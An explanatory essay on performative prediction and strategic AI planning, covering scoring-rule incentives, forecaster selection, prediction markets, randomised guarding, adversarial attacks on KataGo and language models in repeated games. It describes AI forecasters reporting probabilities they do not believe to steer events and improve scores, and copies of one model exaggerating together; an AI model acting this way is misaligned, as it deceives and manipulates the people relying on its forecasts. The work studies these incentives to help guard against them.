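A forecaster that learns how people react to its forecasts may score better by reporting a probability it doesn't believe. Under a proper scoring rule, such as squared error or log loss, forecasters get their best expected score by reporting the probability they believe, but the proof assumes that the report doesn't affect the event. Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues (2023), in *Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules*, studied the case where it does.

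Suppose an AI system publishes the probability p that a start-up will survive the year. Investors read the forecast and put in more money when it is high, so the start-up's actual chance of survival is

q = 0.3 + 0.5·p

The honest forecast is the fixed point, 0.6, since 0.3 + 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.6. The expected squared error of any forecast is

q·(1 − q) + (p − q)²

The first part is the error that remains even if the forecaster knows the true probability, and it shrinks as the event becomes more certain. The second part is the penalty for reporting the wrong probability.

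| Report p | Actual probability q | Error from uncertainty | Penalty for misreporting | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.30 | 0.21 | 0.09 | 0.30 |
| 0.6 | 0.60 | 0.24 | 0 | 0.24 |
| 0.8 | 0.70 | 0.21 | 0.01 | 0.22 |
| 1 | 0.80 | 0.16 | 0.04 | 0.20 |

The total is 0.3 − 0.1p, so the forecaster scores best by reporting that survival is certain, even though one in five such start-ups then fails. In the terms of performative prediction, a forecast of 0.6 is stable and a forecast of 1 is optimal.

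Language models learn to predict text using log loss, which penalises confident mistakes more heavily. Under log loss, the best report in this example is about 0.82, and the start-up's actual chance is then about 0.71. The exaggeration is smaller but still substantial.

Oesterheld and colleagues prove that if the response law is smooth and drawn at random from a broad range of possibilities, a report strictly between 0 and 1 will almost never be both accurate and the best-scoring choice. They also prove that for squared error with two outcomes, the inaccuracy (the gap between p and q) is at most the strength of the reaction times the distance of p from one half. In simulations with five outcomes and 948 random response laws, the average gap was 0.10, equivalent to giving one outcome 7 percentage points too much and another 7 too little.

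The incentive almost disappears when forecasts have little influence. Suppose the honest forecast is still 0.6, but a 10-point rise in the forecast raises the start-up's chance by only 1 point. The best report under squared error is 0.6125, which improves the expected score by only about 0.0001 over the honest forecast. Most AI forecasts today probably have less influence than that, so the problem mainly affects forecasts that many people trust or that control large amounts of money.

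A different scoring rule can help if there are only two outcomes. Oesterheld and colleagues use rules in which the stakes grow exponentially with the forecast. Under one such rule, the forecaster in the example would report 0.62 when the actual probability would be 0.61. But the penalty for a small mistake is about 4,000 times as large near a probability of 2/3 as near 1/2, so a system trained with this rule might forecast badly near 1/2. Oesterheld and colleagues prove that every rule with such a strong guarantee of accuracy has this kind of imbalance. They also prove that with three or more outcomes, no proper scoring rule can make the error arbitrarily small.

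### Steering without a plan

In these calculations, the forecaster knows the response law and chooses a report to exploit it. In the AI researcher Abram Demski's 2019 story "The Parable of Predict-O-Matic", a company builds a machine to make accurate predictions, and people argue about whether training for accuracy alone could teach it to steer events so that its predictions come true, even if no one intended it. LessWrong's index *Self Fulfilling/Refuting Prophecies* lists the story with dozens of related posts.

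Selection between versions could have this effect. Suppose a company runs three versions of its forecaster, which report 0.6, 0.8 and 1 for start-ups like the one in the example, and keeps the version with the lowest average error. It will tend to keep the one that reports 1, even if none of the versions contains any information about investors. Chance would obscure the differences at first, but after about 400 start-ups per version, the gap in average error between the versions that report 0.6 and 1 would be roughly twice its standard error.

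Ordinary retraining, by contrast, treats each recorded outcome as fixed and gives the forecast no credit for affecting it. In the start-up example it would lead to the honest 0.6, as it does on a road where drivers react weakly. Oesterheld and colleagues show that several methods of this kind lead to fixed points under suitable conditions.

Whether a real system would learn to steer events depends partly on how its developers train and select it. Training on questions whose outcomes are already known doesn't reward steering, because the forecasts can't affect those outcomes. Choosing between systems by their record of published forecasts or trading profits could reward it. A very capable system might also work out on its own that it could improve its score by influencing events. Oesterheld and colleagues assume a forecaster with this ability but don't show that any existing system has it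 or would use it.

Even when training leads to a fixed point, which one it reaches depends on where it happened to start. In one example, a newspaper's AI publishes the probability of a bank run, and forecasts of 10%, 60% and 90% would each be correct once published. If the newspaper retrains the AI repeatedly on the results, a first forecast of 59% leads to 10%, while a first forecast of 61% leads to 90%. Both final forecasts are correct, but a bank run is far more likely in the second case.

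### Models that make the same mistakes

A forecast has more influence when many people receive the same one. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (Spiro, 2026) tested three models, GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro, on 568 past yes-or-no questions from Metaculus. The average correlation between two models' errors was 0.77, and it was similar after Spiro removed questions whose answers the models had probably seen in training. With that correlation, averaging three equally accurate models reduces the variance of the error by only about 15%.

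This figure overstates how much the models share mistakes. Spiro measures an error as the forecast minus the outcome, counting "yes" as 1 and "no" as 0, and all the models face the same outcome. Suppose events happen 40% of the time and three forecasters each report 40% plus an independent random mistake of about 10 points. Their errors would still have a correlation of 0.96, because all three forecasts are too low whenever the event happens. All three models also overestimated the chance of "yes", by 7 to 14 percentage points on average, which is better evidence of a shared fault. The models were fairly old and used only the question and its background text, whereas newer systems search the news.

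Newer systems may still share faults, because many use the same underlying models. In a survey after the spring 2026 contest, each of the ten highest-ranked developers who responded reported using a recent version of OpenAI's GPT-5. Sharing a model can also strengthen the incentive to steer. Suppose five investment firms each act on a forecast, and a 10-point rise in any one firm's forecast raises a start-up's chance of survival by 1 point. If each firm uses a different forecaster, each forecaster has little influence, but if all five use the same one, a 10-point rise in its forecast raises the start-up's chance by 5 points, as in the original example.

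Spiro also tested whether AI had already influenced human forecasts, using 179 Metaculus questions that were open both before and after the launch of ChatGPT in November 2022. The crowd's forecasts moved towards the models' forecasts, but this would have happened without any influence if both were approaching the truth. After adjusting for the outcomes, Spiro estimated that the crowd had moved 2.3% of the way towards the models. The 95% confidence interval ran from −2.7% to 7.3%, so the data are consistent with either no influence or a modest amount.

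The test had only about a 23% chance of detecting an effect of the estimated size. It also used forecasts that Spiro collected from later models, because there was no record of ChatGPT's answers to users in early 2023. Metaculus users were more accurate than the models, so they had little reason to defer to the models' forecasts. The result is weak evidence about less experienced people who use today's stronger systems.

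### Telling models about market feedback

Developers could tell an AI forecaster that beliefs affect outcomes. Park (2026) tried this in *Reflexivity as Prompt*, using the investor George Soros's theory of reflexivity. According to this theory, rising share prices can improve companies' actual prospects, for example by making it easier to raise money, and the improvement seems to justify the higher prices until the process reverses.

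Park asked three models to predict whether the American stock market would rise or fall the following month, for 144 months around the dot-com bubble and the 2008 financial crisis. Park removed the dates and rescaled the figures to make these periods harder for the models to recognise. Some prompts contained only past prices, others added company earnings, and the fullest also explained how the feedback works at each stage of a boom and bust. The table shows how many months each model predicted correctly.

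| Model and length of price history | Prices only | With earnings | With earnings and full theory |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5, 60 months | 76 | 76 | 85 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6, 60 months | 81 | 76 | 76 |
| Gemini 3 Pro, 60 months | 79 | 83 | 85 |
| GPT-5, 36 months | 79 | 78 | 73 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6, 36 months | 81 | 81 | 82 |
| Gemini 3 Pro, 36 months | 79 | 80 | 82 |

Someone who guessed at random would get 72 months right on average, with a standard deviation of 6, and most of the changes in the table are smaller than that. Park nevertheless argues that the differences between models are informative and not just noise. The largest change is GPT-5's gain of nine months with the longer history, but GPT-5 lost five months with the shorter one. Park also suggests that the theory made some models expect a crash too early, since a model can know that a boom can't last without knowing when it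 will end.

The experiment tested whether models can use a theory about other people's reactions. It didn't test whether they can allow for reactions to their own forecasts, since the prices were decades old and the models' predictions couldn't change them. Park leaves for future work prompts that describe the forecaster as a market participant.

### Conditional forecasts

Forecasters could report how the outcome depends on what they publish, instead of giving a single number. For the start-up, the system would report a 55% chance of survival if it published a forecast of 50%, 60% if it published 60%, and 75% if it published 90%. Its owner could then see that, of the three, only the 60% forecast would be accurate once published.

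Such forecasts can confuse the effect of an action with the reasons for it. Astral Codex Ten gives the example of asking how likely the Democrats are to win if they nominate a particular socialist. If they would choose a socialist only during an economic crisis, the probability might be high because voters blame the other party for the crisis, even if another candidate would do better then. Similarly, if the system's owner tends to publish 90% only for healthy start-ups, the survival rate after such forecasts doesn't show how much the forecasts helped. The company FutureSearch has added a way to ask its AI for the causal effect, but the answer may still be wrong.

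These forecasts are also hard to score, because the owner publishes only one number and nobody sees what would have followed the others. A forecaster could misreport the untested cases to influence which number the owner chooses. Oesterheld and colleagues cite similar results for experts who advise a decision-maker, and a proposal that the decision-maker sometimes choose at random so that any conditional forecast could be tested.

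### Scoring only hidden forecasts

Researchers have also proposed having AI systems predict what would happen if nobody saw their forecasts. For example, the owner could hide a randomly chosen 5% of forecasts, score only those, and publish the rest. A forecaster that optimizes only its score then has no incentive to steer events, because the forecasts that affect them aren't scored. The Metaculus contests already have this advantage, since they score forecasts that the public can't see.

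But the published forecasts then describe what would happen if nobody read them. On the earlier road where congestion is 0.9 minus 0.6 times the forecast, the system would learn to forecast 0.9, and publishing this would reduce congestion to 0.36. The method works best when people react weakly, or when they want to know what will happen if they do nothing, as a hospital might when estimating a patient's risk without extra care. Hiding the forecast may also fail if people can get nearly the same one from another company's model.

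### Competition between forecasters

In a prediction market, each trader has less influence over the published probability than a single official forecaster. If each of 100 equal traders can move the price only a hundredth as much as that forecaster could, each has almost nothing to gain by steering. Oesterheld and colleagues prove that, in a model of such a market, the price comes close to a fixed point when every trader is small. According to Astral Codex Ten, hundreds of AI agents will bet on each question in future, which would also let people compare systems with different biases.

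This protection depends on the traders acting separately. A hundred agents running the same model could gain by exaggerating together, and work on agents that treat their own choices as evidence about their copies suggests they might do so without communicating. A trader with a large bet may also have reason to change the event by other means. Astral Codex Ten mentions rare cases of people threatening journalists to suppress information that would have made them lose a bet. Competition also doesn't determine which fixed point the market reaches, so traders could settle on a correct forecast of a bank run as easily as on a correct forecast of calm.

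### Randomised disclosure

None of these methods measures how strongly people react. The most direct way to find out is to publish forecasts for some randomly chosen cases and withhold them for others, or to show them to some people and not to others. Researchers have recommended the same kind of randomised trial for medical models.

Comparing published with hidden forecasts gives the average effect of publication, but the owner needs to vary the forecasts to estimate the whole response law. In the start-up example, publishing 50% leads to a survival rate of 55%, and publishing 70% leads to 65%. This difference would reach twice its standard error with about 190 similar start-ups in each group. The owner would also have to publish some forecasts that it knew to be wrong, and real start-ups could lose funding as a result. It could reduce this harm by using small variations around its best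 estimate, but it would then need many more start-ups, because halving the difference between the two forecasts roughly quadruples the number required.

A navigation app can collect this much data in a morning, and a hospital network might collect it in a year. An election forecaster gets one result every few years and can't easily show a forecast to only half the voters.

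## Consequences for AI planning among other agents

An AI system that plans compares several courses of action but usually takes only one. Suppose a delivery company's planning software has always sent the vans out at seven. It has plenty of data on how rival firms behave under that schedule, but none on how they would behave if the vans left at five. If rivals ignore the schedule, ordinary traffic data are enough to estimate the effect of leaving at five. If they respond to it, roads that are now clear at five may become busy, because rivals would have a new reason to use them then.

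A planner never learns what its rejected plans would have led to, whereas a forecaster finds out whether its forecast came true. *Choosing LLMs for Strategic Agent Interactions* (2026) studies a program that decides which language model to send into a repeated game against an unknown opponent. The program sees what its chosen model earned, but not what another model would have earned in the same position. If the opponent adapts, the best choice also keeps changing.

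### Guarding two sites

A planner has one guard for two sites, A and B. It loses 2 if an attack on A succeeds and 1 if an attack on B succeeds. Each night an intruder attacks one site and succeeds only if the guard is at the other. All past attacks were on A, so the shortest rule that fits the record is "the intruder attacks A". A planner that believes this rule guards A every night and expects to lose nothing. An intruder who foresees this will attack B, and the planner will lose 1 each night.

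Now let the planner guard A with probability g. Its expected loss is

2·(1 − g) if the intruder attacks A

g if the intruder attacks B

The two are equal when g = 2/3, which makes the expected loss 2/3 whichever site the intruder chooses. With any other g, the intruder can do more damage by picking the right site.

Retraining on recent attacks makes matters worse. If a planner always guards the site attacked the night before, an intruder who knows this will attack the other site each time. The planner then alternates between guarding A and B, and the losses alternate between 1 and 2.

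| Planner's policy | Average loss if the intruder always attacks A | Average loss if the intruder foresees the policy |
|---|---|---|
| Always guard A | 0 | 1 |
| Guard the site attacked last | 0 | 1.5 |
| Guard A with probability 0.8 | 0.4 | 0.8 |
| Guard A with probability 2/3 | 0.67 | 0.67 |

If the intruder would never think of attacking B, the best policy is to guard A every night. The cautious planner randomises instead, giving up 0.67 a night for protection it doesn't need.

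### When to announce a plan

The planner can safely publish the odds, because an intruder who knows them still can't gain more than 2/3 on average. But an intruder who sees the nightly roster will always attack the unguarded site. The planner then loses 1 on two nights out of three and 2 on the third, an average of 1.33, which is more than it would lose by always guarding A.

Publishing the odds can even help the planner. Suppose the intruder gains as much from a successful attack as the planner loses, and every attempt takes effort worth 0.7. The expected gain of 0.67 is less than that, so an intruder who knows the odds won't attack, but one who has to guess them might. *Do Language Models Mix?* (Foster, 2026) mentions random tax audits, which deter evasion, and random sales, which keep rivals and shoppers from anticipating prices.

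Announcing the exact action makes sense when other people want to coordinate with it. A shop publishes its opening hours so that customers come when it is open, but it does not publish when it takes cash to the bank.

### Change caused by the planner's own policy

*Solipsistic Superintelligence is Unlikely to be Cooperative* (Trivedi, Jaques and colleagues, 2026) argues that mainstream AI research treats the world as if it did not respond to AI systems. In the paper's hypothetical example, three competing reservation services learn to make phantom bookings so that their own users always get a table. Restaurants respond by overbooking, and the evening ends with empty tables and hundreds of people who can't get dinner, although each service has done what its designers asked.

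Their term for this kind of change is "endogenous non-stationarity". It occurs when using a policy alters how the environment behaves, or alters the measured reward, because other agents adapt to the policy. A seasonal fall in demand doesn't count, since it would have happened anyway. They call a policy self-undermining if the adjustments that improve its results on past data make its results worse once others have adapted. In symbols,

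∇J_train · ∇J_deploy < 0

where J_train is performance on past data, J_deploy is performance after others adapt, and ∇ is the direction in which performance rises fastest.

In the guard example, if all past attacks fell on A, raising g always improves the planner's results on past data. Against an intruder who foresees the policy, raising g improves results until g reaches 2/3 and worsens them after that. Learning from past data is therefore useful up to a point, even when the opponent adapts.

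Trivedi and colleagues expect the problem to grow with capability, because a system that exploits a pattern more thoroughly gives others a stronger reason to break it. They doubt that a very capable system could avoid this by predicting how others will adapt, because a new system creates situations for which no data exist, people may react to the prediction itself, and the possible combinations of reactions are too many to work through. They add that even a system with perfect foresight would have no right to impose its solution on people who had no say in it. In their view, AI systems should instead take part in the process by which a society settles on one of several stable arrangements, which they call "cooperation".

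The formal part of the argument is weaker than the title suggests. Its main proposition assumes that other agents' adaptations hurt the system enough to outweigh the direct benefit of exploiting the pattern. The conclusion follows almost immediately from that assumption, so the argument depends on how often it holds. It fails for some of the paper's examples. Pricing algorithms that learn to keep prices high harm customers but benefit the firms that use them, and people who lose their sense of direction by relying on satellite navigation come to need it more. The replies about prediction also don't cover a planner that guards A two-thirds of the time, which limits its losses without predicting anyone.

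### Beating a superhuman Go program

The best-known demonstration that a strong planner can have habits that opponents can exploit comes from the board game Go. KataGo, a program far stronger than any human, learned by playing against itself. It plans ahead as if its opponent would choose moves the same way it does.

Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022), in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, trained an adversary against a frozen copy of KataGo. When the adversary looked ahead, it used KataGo's neural network to predict KataGo's replies. Its training took less than 14% of the compute used to train KataGo. It won more than 97% of its games against KataGo at a superhuman setting, but it plays Go badly and loses to amateurs. It wins by luring KataGo into letting it capture a large ring-shaped group of stones. Human experts have since used the same trick to beat KataGo without a computer's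 help.

KataGo's developer responded by adding examples of the attack to its training. In *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024) tested this defence and two others. One had attacker and defender take turns training against each other for nine rounds, and the other used a vision transformer, a different type of neural network. Each defence failed against a new adversary trained to beat the finished program. When the defending program made about 65,000 search steps per move, these adversaries won 56% of games against the version trained on examples, 42% against the nine-round version and 78% against the vision transformer.

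The defences helped somewhat. The nine-round version lost only a few per cent of games to attacks it had trained against. A further adversary, trained with less than 5% of that version's computing, won 81% of games when the defender made 512 search steps per move, but only 4% when it made 4,096. *Beyond the Board*, by the research organisation FAR.AI, describes a smaller drop in win rate for another attack, from 65% to 27%, when KataGo searched 16 times as much. Most of the successful attacks were variations on the same ring, which a novice can quickly learn to avoid. The programs seem to have learned to handle particular versions of the ring without learning what those versions have in common.

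Ordinary matches may not reveal such weaknesses. *Unsound Search with Policy and Value Networks* (2026) tested agents for the card game Legends of Code and Magic. Agents that were closely matched when they played each other were 28 points apart against a learner trained to exploit them, although this test used only one training run per agent.

### Language models in repeated games

Unlike KataGo, language models can change their play during a match by using the record of earlier rounds in their input. In *Discovering Differences in Strategic Behavior between Humans and LLMs*, Wang, Kasenberg and colleagues (2026) had four models play 300-round matches of rock-paper-scissors against 15 simple programs. Some mostly followed a fixed pattern, such as playing whatever would beat the opponent's last move. Others tracked the opponent's habits and played to beat its predicted next move.

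Gemini 2.5 Pro, Gemini 2.5 Flash and GPT-5.1 beat the fixed patterns more often than 411 human players had, largely because they identified the patterns sooner. They did less well against the programs that tracked their play. They scored only slightly better than random choice against the two hardest programs, although a player who worked out what those programs predicted could have won almost every round.

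Wang and colleagues then searched for short computer programs that reproduced each player's choices. The one for Gemini 2.5 Pro predicts the opponent's next move from the opponent's previous move, and the one for GPT-5.1 uses a larger table of past moves. None of the programs they found allows for an opponent who is also predicting the player. The search favoured short programs, so it could have missed deeper reasoning that affected only a few moves. But the weak results against the adaptive opponents suggest there was little such reasoning.

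*Assessing mentalization in humans and large language models* (Sohail, Zhong and colleagues, 2026) reports more sophisticated play. In its inspection game, the language model is an employee who chooses each round whether to work or shirk, while a program acting as the employer chooses whether to inspect. The program takes account of what the employee expects it to do. The table shows average points per round over 150 rounds, with an ordinary prompt and with one that made the model predict the employer's choice first.

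| Model | Ordinary prompt | Prediction first |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 14.2 | 22.4 |
| DeepSeek | 18.0 | 25.1 |
| GPT-4.1 | 18.5 | 27.8 |
| GPT-5 | 26.6 | Not tested |

GPT-5 did about as well as the 67 people who played the same game, and so did GPT-4.1 with the second prompt. Better predictions can't fully explain why the second prompt helped, because only GPT-4.1 predicted the employer better than chance, and Gemini's predictions were worse than chance. Groups that switched more often between working and shirking earned more, so the prompt may have helped partly by making the models less repetitive.

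The same researchers' rock-paper-scissors test provides the strongest evidence that a language model can model an opponent who models it. Players faced three programs for 40 rounds each, and each program reasoned one step further than the last. GPT-5 adjusted its depth of reasoning to each program and scored higher than the human players. However, each program kept to one depth for all 40 rounds, while a human opponent could change depth during play.

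Liu, Li and colleagues (2026) argue in *Recursive Reasoning or Statistical Extrapolation?* that models mostly extend trends. In each of six rounds, they had 50 GPT-5 agents decide whether to pay an announced price to join a shared project. The project was worth more to each participant when more agents joined. For perfectly rational agents, the number who join depends only on the current price, so the order of the prices shouldn't matter. The table shows the typical gap between the actual and the rational number of participants when the project's value to each participant depended only weakly on how many others joined.

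| Order of the same six prices | No history shown | Last three rounds shown |
|---|---|---|
| Rising | 6.2 | 0.8 |
| Falling | 9.0 | 2.1 |
| Swings that narrow | 15.9 | 7.3 |
| Swings that widen | 17.2 | 3.3 |

The gaps were smallest when prices followed a trend, which fits the idea of extrapolation, but history also helped a great deal when the swings widened. Agents who saw no history couldn't know the order of the prices, yet their gaps ranged from 6 to 17, so something else must have differed between the runs. Using history isn't necessarily a mistake, since the other agents weren't perfectly rational and their past choices were evidence of what they would do. The clearest failure came when agents depended strongly on one another and the swings narrowed. In that case, three rounds of history reduced the gap only from 18.7 to 14.2.

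### Models that cannot toss a coin

A planner may know that it should be unpredictable and still act predictably. Foster tested six models, including Claude Haiku 5.5 and GPT-6 Luna, on a single round of matching pennies in which one way of matching paid the player up to eight times the basic prize. In equilibrium, this player still chooses each action half the time, because the opponent will avoid the match with the larger prize. When that prize was at its largest, the models chose the action that could win it in 95% to 99.7% of their replies. In an earlier experiment, people chose it 96% of the time. In a sample of replies, several models worked out the correct odds in writing and then simply picked one action.

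Foster also told the models to choose between two letters with stated probabilities. When they reasoned before answering, they nearly always chose the likelier letter. A model with this habit, told to guard site A on two-thirds of nights, would guard it every night and lose 1 to a clever intruder instead of 2/3. When the models were shown their earlier choices and asked to pick a letter with probability 1/3, two of them usually picked it exactly three times in ten, so an opponent who kept count could often predict the last few choices. These habits come from the model, so an intruder who has studied one company's planner may be able to exploit every other company that uses the same planner.

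Some of the problem may come from the training that makes models follow instructions. *Base Models Beat Aligned Models at Randomness and Creativity* (2025) had models play rock-paper-scissors against a program with access to their probabilities for each move. Models with this training were more predictable than models without it, and did worse.

### What planners can do about it

One remedy is to train against opponents that keep adapting. *GPT-Red* (2026) describes training in which one language model invents attacks, such as hostile instructions hidden in a document, while another learns to resist them. The defenders steadily improved at resisting attacks they had not met in training, although the attackers often settled on a narrow class of attack. In the Go experiments, defending against a known attack took little computing, but finding new attacks took 18 times as much as defending against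 them. *Robust Agents in Open-Ended Worlds* (2025) describes a method that varies the opponent and the surroundings together, so that the agent meets more combinations. Even so, an agent can train only against opponents that a person or program has produced.

An explicit model of the opponent can help an agent evaluate plans it hasn't tried, much as a structural model lets an economist estimate the effect of a new policy. In *SOM* (2026), a language model describes which factors drive the opponent's decisions, then predicts the next move. *StratFormer* (2026) applies opponent modelling to a small version of poker, departing from equilibrium play to exploit weak opponents and staying close to it against strong ones. It made extra gains against most of the opponents in its tests. Meulemans and colleagues go further and propose that agents learn from a predicted future, including their own actions,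 because what worked in the past becomes outdated as opponents learn.

An opponent can feign weakness. An intruder could attack A for a month, until the planner concludes that B is safe, and then empty B. Yang (2025), in *Do LLMs Know When to Flip a Coin?*, found that even strong language models stopped randomising when they faced weaker opponents, which helps only if the opponents really are weak. Guarding A with probability 0.8 is a compromise that loses less than the 2/3 policy to a naive intruder and limits the loss to 0.8 if the intruder is pretending.

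Randomising needs no model of the opponent. The 2/3 policy keeps the expected loss at 2/3 whatever the intruder wants or believes, provided the planner has correctly estimated the damage at each site and keeps the nightly draw secret. All six language models matched the stated probabilities closely when Foster gave them a random number generator. But when they played the game and decided for themselves whether to use it, four still let a well-informed opponent gain about 4% to 14% more than in equilibrium. It is safer for the owner to fix the odds and let the generator choose. Where no generator is available, a prompting method called *String Seed of Thought* (2025) made a model's moves random enough for it to defend against a strong rock-paper-scissors program in 100-game matches.

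A planner, like a forecaster, needs a randomised trial to find out how real people respond to an untried plan, preferably a small and reversible one. A company with 100 pairs of sites could test a new guard schedule at five of them. But the trial may overstate how well the schedule works. Intruders might take months to notice a change at five sites, or not bother to study it, and then learn it quickly once the company used it everywhere. A patient intruder might even hold back until then.

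Some trials are also harder to undo than they look. Trivedi and colleagues warn that introducing a powerful system can move people into a worse arrangement that habits and infrastructure then make hard to leave. A reservation service could stop making phantom bookings overnight, but restaurants that had learned to overbook would have no reason to stop until they trusted bookings again.
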